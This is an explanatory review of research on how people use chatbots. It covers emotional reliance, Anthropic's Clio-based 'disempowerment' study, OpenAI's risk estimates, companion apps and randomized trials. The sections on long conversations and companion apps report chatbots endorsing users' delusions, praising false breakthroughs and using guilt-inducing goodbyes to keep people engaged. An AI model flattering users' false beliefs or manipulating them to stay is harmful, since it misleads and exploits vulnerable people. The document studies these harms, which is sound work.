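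These studies conflict less than they appear to. A person can open every conversation with "can you help me" and still confide more by the twentieth message, which Zhu and colleagues would not have seen. Hicke and Tomlinson labeled each conversation with one subject and one purpose, so a worried aside about a marriage in a conversation about tax would not have changed either label. The growth in companion use is also small in absolute terms. It rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of turns, or three to four more in every hundred, which leaves most of a person's habits unchanged.

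The findings differ on whether people use a chatbot for a wider range of things over time. Copilot users had 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. People who donated their ChatGPT conversations took up a wider range of topics, especially after May 2024. Differences between the products may explain this. Copilot was part of a search engine, and 62% of its conversations at the start of the study were simple factual lookups. ChatGPT was a general chatbot that gained more natural voice conversation during the study period.

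Changes in ChatGPT may also explain much of the growing intimacy. Participants addressed it in human-like ways, such as calling it "you" or making small talk, in 20–30% of turns throughout the period, while the share of its own messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from 30% to around 60%. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the conversations became more human-like because of the model's output, not because users changed how they wrote. Warmer replies may have encouraged people to treat ChatGPT as a companion. They may also have affected the labels, because the annotator saw the whole conversation and could have mistaken a friendlier chatbot for a more attached user.

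WildChat offers some evidence that a new model can disrupt habits. Zhu and colleagues found 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled by their last GPT-3.5 conversations, but it became about as varied as a new user's when they began using GPT-4. These people chose to switch, perhaps because they had new tasks in mind. Even so, the most plausible reading of the three studies is that people keep their habits while a chatbot stays the same and revise some of them when it changes. A stronger test would follow people before and after they got a new model and compare them with similar people who kept the old one.

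Intimate use may be a stable habit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) examined 439 people who completed two surveys about their use of social chatbots. Those who used a chatbot for companionship or disclosed personal matters to it when first surveyed tended to still do so at the second survey. But people who had lost interest may have been less likely to complete the second survey.

Averages can also hide large changes in a few users. If one user in 100 tripled their use of a chatbot for emotional support and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 2%, assuming they all started at the same level. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that individuals may change in different directions without affecting the study's averages. Their finding that most people change little is therefore compatible with a few becoming deeply attached to a chatbot.

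### Why a return visit is not a sign of reliance

Companies generally treat return visits as a good sign. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper about a chatbot that answers questions about data, reports D7 retention, the share of users who come back exactly seven days after their first day of use. Someone who asks for football statistics every Saturday would count towards it. D7 retention was 2.39 times as high after an upgrade, which the paper presents as evidence of stronger engagement.

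A return visit to a chatbot is not evidence of emotional reliance, which means depending on it for emotional support in ways that damage relationships or well-being or interfere with obligations. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, the most frequent Copilot users turned to it more for work and less for small talk than other people did. Programming made up 8.9% of their conversations, compared with 5.1% among the least active users, and small talk made up 1.5%, compared with 2.4%. Deming reports that relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, so most people who return to it presumably do so for other reasons.

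Counting return visits can also miss people who rely on a chatbot. If someone confides in ChatGPT every night in the same thread, the log shows one conversation and no return visits. Counting the days a person writes would solve that problem, but it would not distinguish someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce instead of calling friends from someone who does both.

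## How often companies find risky conversations in their own logs

Visit counts don't show which people rely on a chatbot, but companies also have the text of their conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used language models to search that text for signs of delusion, crisis and emotional dependence, and both found such signs to be rare. Anthropic reported a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 1 in 1,400 ChatGPT users shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of weekly users. Outsiders cannot read the conversations behind either figure.

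### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Anthropic does this work with Clio, a tool now called Anthropic Insights (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An analysis starts with a random sample of conversations. A language model reads each one and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. Each answer is called a facet. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so if a man tells Claude that his neighbours are watching him through his television, the facet might read "user seeks confirmation that neighbours are spying on him". Software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns, directly.

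Clio then turns each written facet into a vector and groups similar facets using k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each facet to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its facets, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The man's conversation is grouped with others about surveillance.

Next, Clio drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A language model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, and another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Analysts see the summaries and group sizes, but never the man's own words. A run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

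Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It identified their categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject. The test does not measure whether Clio can tell when a chatbot has confirmed a delusion, which takes more judgment.

Outside researchers dispute how well Clio protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a local copy of Clio to leak details of invented medical chats. A later audit for Anthropic found no way to identify users, but the researchers argue that it does not rule out such leaks.

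The privacy steps also limit what researchers can learn. Dropping small groups removes unusual cases, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single instance of extreme misuse. Clio also treats each conversation separately, so if the man opens a new chat the next night, it does not connect the two conversations.

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they turn off the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, which would let the company follow a single user. A few authorised employees may also read flagged conversations. To protect users, Anthropic does not use these powers in its published research.

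### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest published search for harmful conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have this effect.

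The researchers distinguish three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential arises when Claude endorses a false or unfounded claim, for example by telling a user that an ambiguous text message proves someone loves them. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users let Claude decide what is right, perhaps by asking whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over personal decisions to Claude, such as what to write to a partner.

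A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover the kinds of disempowerment potential, and the other four cover "amplifying factors", conditions that may make harm more likely without being harmful themselves.

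| Scale | Meaning of a severe rating | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |
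| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 300 | 1 in 48 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 360 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 390 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or deity | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2,800 |

The rates for severe ratings come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The rates in the last column are calculated from the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed at the two higher levels.

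Of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, reality distortion is the most common among severe cases and action distortion the least common, but the order reverses when moderate cases count too. Including moderate cases multiplies the rate for reality distortion by about six and the rate for action distortion by more than fifty.

The risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software accounts for about 40% of Claude's conversations, so the overall rate is far lower than the rate for conversations seeking personal advice.

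Among conversations rated at least moderate for reliance and dependency, the scale closest to emotional reliance, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the others had some human support but relied on Claude to fill gaps. On the attachment scale, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner.

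### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against one person, who rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation as mild would fail only on severe cases.

The 50 conversations also came from user feedback data and were chosen to include many that seemed severe, so they cannot be used to measure how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. The study found severe cases in 1 in 1,300 conversations. If Opus made that mistake in even 1 in 1,000 conversations, there would be more false cases than the study found in total.

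The group summaries revealed one kind of mistake. Among the 539 conversations rated as having at least moderate authority projection, the second most common type had the roles reversed. Users had made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant, which the scale was not meant to measure.

Screening, by contrast, would make the published rates slightly too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise estimate.

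### Potential harm and actual harm

A severe rating for reality distortion potential means Claude said something that could badly mislead the user. The user may have ignored it, or may already have held the belief just as firmly. To find cases where harm seemed to have occurred, Sharma and colleagues had Opus look for further signs in conversations with at least moderate potential. These signs included users acting on false beliefs or regretting messages Claude had written for them.

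Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). Some people in the first group had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions, and most still held the distorted belief. People in the second group sent Claude's words to a partner or relative, then wrote things such as "it wasn't me". The study found no case of actual value judgment distortion.

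Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because someone who comes to regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But this assumes that the cases Opus found are real, and the team had only a handful of confirmed examples to check its labels against. About 7,200 conversations had at least moderate reality distortion potential, so if Opus wrongly saw signs of actual harm in 5% of them, those mistakes would make up half of the 720 cases. Even when a case is correctly labeled, Claude may not have caused the belief, since the user may have held it before the conversation.

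Disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm generally became more common as the rating for each amplifying factor rose. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest links with actual harm. However, the same model rated everything from the same transcript, so an alarming rating on one measure may have raised the others. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so they do not show whether attachment came before the false belief.

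### Long conversations in the Anthropic study

Many of the most troubling groups consist of long conversations. In one group, Claude endorsed users' claims that they were being stalked or watched, over roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In another, it endorsed users' claims to be time travellers, cosmic warriors or divine incarnations, over roughly 25 to more than 200 exchanges. Conversations in which Claude praised supposed breakthroughs in physics or mathematics typically had 15 to 60 exchanges.

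These ranges do not show that longer conversations are riskier. Sharma and colleagues do not report rates by conversation length, or how long ordinary conversations in their sample were. Part of the link between length and risk also comes from their instructions to Opus to treat a sustained pattern as more serious than a single lapse, since a conversation of three exchanges has little room for a sustained pattern. They also told Opus to consider how densely lapses occur, which reduces the bias from long conversations having more chances for a lapse.

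In most of the study's conversations where reality distortion potential was at least moderate, it grew over time as users added new claims to those Claude had already endorsed. The other two kinds usually stayed level, with users asking for one verdict or script after another. We would expect this pattern if false beliefs build on themselves and requests for advice only repeat.

But Opus based this on summaries of 132 groups of conversations, rather than tracking the conversations message by message. It judged whether each summary described an escalating pattern, and the team weighted the answers by group size. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Escalation may therefore be less common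 in the conversations than in the summaries.

### Rising rates and high ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had shared with the company by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic keeps these for longer. The team analysed 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

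The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone would not explain. A shift toward personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more troubled people may have started giving feedback.

Better models could also have changed the sample by giving people fewer failures to complain about. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the only change was that some complaints disappeared, and none of those missing conversations were risky, the share of risky conversations would have seen a relative increase of about 11%. That is probably too little to explain a sharp rise, but users may also have changed which good conversations they rated.

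Users gave risky conversations better ratings than average. About 80% of rated conversations received a thumbs up, and the share was higher for each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just because people rate personal advice more generously than code. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion also scored above average. Those with signs of actual action distortion scored well below average, as expected, because regret was one of the signs Opus looked for.

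This is a reason not to train chatbots on user approval alone, although nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so the model did not favor such replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them either.

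### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, along with changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users and the share of messages that involve each type of risk. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

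| Risk | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Signs of suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

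OpenAI did not publish how many messages were sent by users who showed signs of attachment, so its figures don't establish how much of their ChatGPT use involves attachment. If they sent as many messages as the average user, about a fifth of their messages would have to contain such signs to make up 0.03% of the total, which would suggest that attachment dominates their use. If they sent ten times as many, the share would be about 2%, which would suggest that attachment is a small part of very heavy use.

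Most personal use does not appear to involve this kind of attachment. In Deming's data, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That is about 60 times the share with signs of heightened attachment.

A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and far higher if different people did. Neither total would show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because any group of 800 million people includes many with serious mental illness.

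OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It gives no sample size or error rate. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change. A lower figure next year could therefore reflect a changed definition rather than fewer people in trouble.

### Why the companies' rates are not comparable

The same events can produce very different rates depending on what a company counts. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations of ten messages in a week, and one person writes three worrying messages in a single conversation. That is 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.003% of messages. The problem would look about one thirtieth as large if the company reported the share of messages instead of the share of users.

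Differences in definition matter just as much. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is almost the same as Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential, but OpenAI counts users who show signs of illness, while Anthropic rates how the chatbot handles users' beliefs. If the man who fears his television tells ChatGPT about it and gets a sensible reply, he may still count toward OpenAI's figure. The same exchange with Claude should be rated "none" for reality distortion, although it may count as vulnerable. If Claude misleads a healthy user with fabricated information, the conversation can add to Anthropic's figure, but a similar one with ChatGPT would not add to OpenAI's.

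In OpenAI's automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations, the updated ChatGPT model's replies met the company's standards 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of risk. OpenAI notes that these results do not represent ordinary use. For real conversations, it published only the relative improvement. It estimates that the update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% cut could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, readers cannot work out how many people in crisis still get a poor reply, which would be the closest equivalent to Anthropic's measure.

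Whether attachment appears more common with Claude or ChatGPT depends on the threshold. OpenAI reports it in 0.15% of users, while Anthropic reports it in 0.08% of conversations when counting only severe cases and 0.28% when including moderate ones. The two chatbots also have different mixes of uses. A service that attracts more programmers will have a lower rate per conversation, even if people who come for comfort are equally attached to both chatbots.

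### Outside checks

Outside researchers object that they have to take these figures on trust. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), AI researchers say companies release only the data they want others to see. One of them, Anka Reuel, says, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Anthropic has partly met this objection. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could apply the same scales to their own logs, and researchers could test them on conversations they can read. In 2026 Anthropic also let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR, design their own studies with Clio, each covering about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups may publish unflattering results. Their studies looked at how people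 work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so they do not test the disempowerment rates.

The groups could not check Clio's labels either, because they received only totals and summaries. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. It had the groups test their questions on WildChat first, where they could compare the answers with the actual conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations, which contain less casual and creative use.

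Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the summaries misleading. Its staff noticed the problem while reviewing the output. A badly worded question that produced believable answers would be much harder to spot.

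## Emotional reliance in ChatGPT usage data, surveys and a randomized trial

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, but the estimate does not explain why. These users may have grown attached by talking to it for hours, or they may have talked to it that much because they were already lonely. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published two linked studies of emotional use. Phang and colleagues used automated analysis to study over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and also surveyed users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a 28-day randomized trial.

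In both studies, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence than other users. The trial randomized the kind of chatbot people used and what they talked about, but not how long they talked, so the link between heavy use and dependence is a correlation even in the trial.

### Classifiers for emotional conversations

Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers to find affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as seeking support or using a pet name. Each classifier is a question that an LLM annotator answers. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. Of the 20 narrower ones, 12 concern the user's messages, for example whether the user is upset when ChatGPT is unavailable. Six concern the chatbot's messages, and two concern a user message together with the reply.

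To save computation, the software runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one has returned a yes, and otherwise records a no. If a user calls ChatGPT "my love" throughout a cheerful conversation about recipes and no broad classifier returns a yes, the affection is not recorded. The team checked each classifier against only a small set of examples and treats the results as descriptive statistics.

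In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers detected cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. However, the trial did not show that speaking to a chatbot makes people more emotional.

### A small group of heavy users

The main analysis covers Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. The team identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day, added them to a group of "power users", and tracked them for up to three months, with new people joining as the study went on. The detailed results come from the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

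Every type of affective cue the classifiers measured was more common in power users' conversations than in those of randomly chosen voice users, and some, including pet names, were more than twice as common. Yet most power users almost never showed a given cue. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The team ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who expressed the most affection were not necessarily those who showed the most distress.

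To see whether people changed over time, Phang and colleagues looked at users with at least 14 days of activity, about half of the power users. For each user, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained a given cue and fitted a straight line through the daily shares. Someone who went from using pet names in one out of five conversations to three out of five would have a rising line. Most users had flat or falling lines, and a small group had rising ones.

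How people entered the study may explain part of the fall. If they were also unusually emotional on their day of exceptionally heavy use, later days would look calmer even if nothing lasting had changed. Some lines would also rise by chance, because a few weeks of erratic days rarely produce a perfectly flat line. The people with rising lines are the most worth studying, but their number doesn't show how many people are becoming dependent.

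### What users said about ChatGPT

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on ChatGPT's website offered both groups 11 multiple-choice questions. The team received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The survey missed people who never opened the website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. In both groups, only a minority called it a friend or preferred it to face-to-face conversation, so heavy use and attachment evidently overlap only in part.

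Each survey response included the user's internal identifier, so the team could compare answers with conversations. Only about 400 people had both completed the survey and held enough of their conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it. ChatGPT also used pet names with them more often.

Part of this match is unavoidable, because one classifier's instructions list "referring to the chatbot as a friend" as a sign that someone is using it to relieve loneliness. The comparison is good evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but not that the friendship harms them.

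### The 28-day trial

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, asked them to use a specially created ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day, and paid $100 to those who finished. Only 981 people (39%) finished.

The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a more engaging voice. It also assigned each person one of three daily tasks. Some people got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others got practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

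| Outcome | Scale | First measured | People who used ChatGPT longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | Start of study | Were lonelier |
| Socialization with other people | 0–5 | Start of study | Socialized less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | End of week 1 | Were more dependent |
| Problematic use, such as loss of control | 1–5 | End of week 1 | Had more problems |

By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely than at the start, but they also socialized less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have happened without one.

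In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the modality or the task. In the first version, they had reported a widely noticed result that people assigned to either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time.

Comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot undoes some of the randomization, because they chose how long to use it after being assigned to a group. For example, an engaging voice might keep almost anyone talking for ten minutes, while only lonely people type for that long. Among ten-minute users, the voice group would then look less lonely than the text group even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

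Modality may still have effects that did not reach significance. With about 327 people in each modality, a comparison of two modalities had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.2 standard deviations, before adjusting for starting scores, and could easily have missed smaller differences. People who disliked their assigned chatbot may also have been among the 1,558 who did not finish.

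In the randomized trial, the engaging voice produced more affective cues than the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more of their own. People assigned to voice also did not show clearly more cues than people assigned to text. The large gap between voice and text on the real service therefore probably exists because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Someone with only the logs could have mistaken that choice for an effect of the voice.

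### Why heavy users did worse

Most participants did little more than the study required. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged as much as 28. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most had significant decreases in socialization and increases in emotional dependence. The most common condition in that group was the engaging voice with no set task. Among people free to choose their topics, small talk made up a larger share of conversations as use increased.

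Across all participants, the correlation between total time spent and change in socialization was −0.217. Time spent therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (the square of the correlation).

One explanation is that people with few social contacts used ChatGPT more and would have become more isolated anyway. Phang and colleagues published the correlations needed to check this. People who socialized less at the start did use ChatGPT more, but only slightly (r = −0.09). They also tended to socialize a little more by the end (r = −0.069), probably because unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average. Together, these two links would make heavy users' social lives seem to improve. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable, where u is use, c is change in socialization and s is starting socialization, gives

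r(u,c | s) = (r(u,c) − r(u,s) · r(c,s)) / √((1 − r(u,s)²)(1 − r(c,s)²)) = (−0.217 − 0.006) / 0.994 ≈ −0.22

The correlation hardly changes, so starting levels of socialization cannot explain it, but events during the month still could. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. A few extra minutes a day with a chatbot also seem unlikely to take much time away from friends.

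Participants' initial scores on all four outcomes predicted their final scores, and those who started out lonelier showed more affective cues in their conversations. In the first analysis, people with high initial dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons and needs a new trial to confirm it. Those two outcomes were first measured at the end of the first week, so the trial could not detect any dependence that had formed by then.

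### An experiment that varied the chatbot's warmth

A larger trial has since changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a technique that acts inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as vectors. A steering vector v is an extra one, which researchers add to the model's own vectors h to push its replies in a chosen direction:

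h′ = h + λv

The vector in this study makes a chatbot seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest. The chatbot is effusive at λ = 1, behaves as usual at λ = 0, and is cold and formal at λ = −1.

Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of λ and had them talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. The table compares warm chatbots (λ above 0) with cold ones (λ below 0), and emotional topics with political ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100.

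| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The team randomly assigned both the chatbot and the topic, so these differences are effects of those two factors, not of who chose them. Warmth also raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner. "Reliance" here includes wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice, which is milder than emotional reliance.

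In the first session, people found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also describe in addiction.

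They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. If both trends were random and unrelated, about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance, since there are four possible combinations. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

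At the end of the month of conversations, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate group who had talked to it only once, a month earlier, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies about 28%. The study did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not measurably change emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The estimates are precise, with a 95% confidence interval for emotional health of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues also found no significant effects on loneliness in their trial. The two trials' results differ more on attachment, perhaps because Kirk and colleagues had twice as many participants, compared more extreme personalities and asked about sadness at parting instead of using a clinical-style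 dependence scale.

### The age of the models

The ChatGPT data date from late 2024, when GPT-4o powered Advanced Voice Mode. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model far smaller than the best models of that year. Chatbots in late 2026 are much more capable, and people may respond to them differently.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10 and found that scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model of 2025 behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, while attachment peaked at about 0.5 and fell when the chatbot became effusive. If the trend had continued, newer chatbots would be closer to the setting that creates the most attachment. But companies can reverse the trend, and OpenAI's October 2025 update was meant to discourage emotional reliance.

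### Companion apps

Attachment is easier to find on services built for it, such as Character.AI, whose characters range from film heroes to romantic partners and therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions, which let the researchers compare survey answers with actual use.

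Only 11.8% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. Of those who donated chats, 93% had at least one companionship conversation. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of sessions, but sessions average about 100 messages, so one brief personal disclosure could be enough for a session to count. Much of the romantic conversation was role play.

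People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48). The result was similar when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions (−0.32) or from the donated chats (−0.27). In the survey, more intense use was associated with higher well-being among people who came mainly for other reasons (0.30), but had almost no association with well-being among those who came for companionship (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). This difference between the groups was significant for only one of the three measures of companionship.

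Zhang and colleagues surveyed users at only one point in time, so unhappy people seeking companionship could equally well explain the results. They raise this possibility themselves, and found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the service for company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the study as a warning against confiding in chatbots.

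An app's design can also prolong its use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how six companion apps reply when users say goodbye. Five used manipulative replies, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, or describing the character physically holding them back. In an experiment with members of the general public, these replies made people stay longer. Time spent therefore partly reflects the app's design, although researchers often treat it as a measure of the user's need. Someone who writes 20 more messages after trying to leave looks more dependent in the log than someone whose app simply said goodnight.

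### Loneliness and heavy use over time

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over a year to see whether chatbot use or loneliness tended to change first. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

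In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but surprising that chatbot use may in turn make them lonelier. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because it appears with only one of the two measures and the analysis was exploratory.

In the year-long Character.AI study reported in *Living with AI Companions*, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them a year later, which suggests that heavy use can lead to more personal use. Intensity at the start did not directly predict later well-being (β = −0.03). People still heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But engagement, time with others and well-being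 were all measured in that second survey, so the order could be the reverse. People who feel low may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot. More than 60% of the original participants did not return for the second survey.

Experiments can show whether using a chatbot at all affects loneliness, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. A preregistered study by Ruo-Ning Li, Folk and colleagues compared repeated conversations with a highly supportive chatbot to repeated conversations with a randomly chosen human peer. Talking to the human was better for loneliness, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which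 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the same disagreement across the wider literature. Some studies link heavy use of companion apps to loneliness and dependence, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. Many of these findings are compatible, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without changing how many friends they have. The studies also measure different things, since some follow light users for a month and others survey people who have used a companion app heavily for years.

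Current evidence indicates that lonely people use chatbots more, though the tendency was slight in the ChatGPT trial. Kirk and colleagues randomized the chatbot's manner and the topic of conversation, and showed that both can also create some attachment. It is still unknown whether hours of daily use make people lonelier, because none of these experiments assigned anyone to use a chatbot that much.

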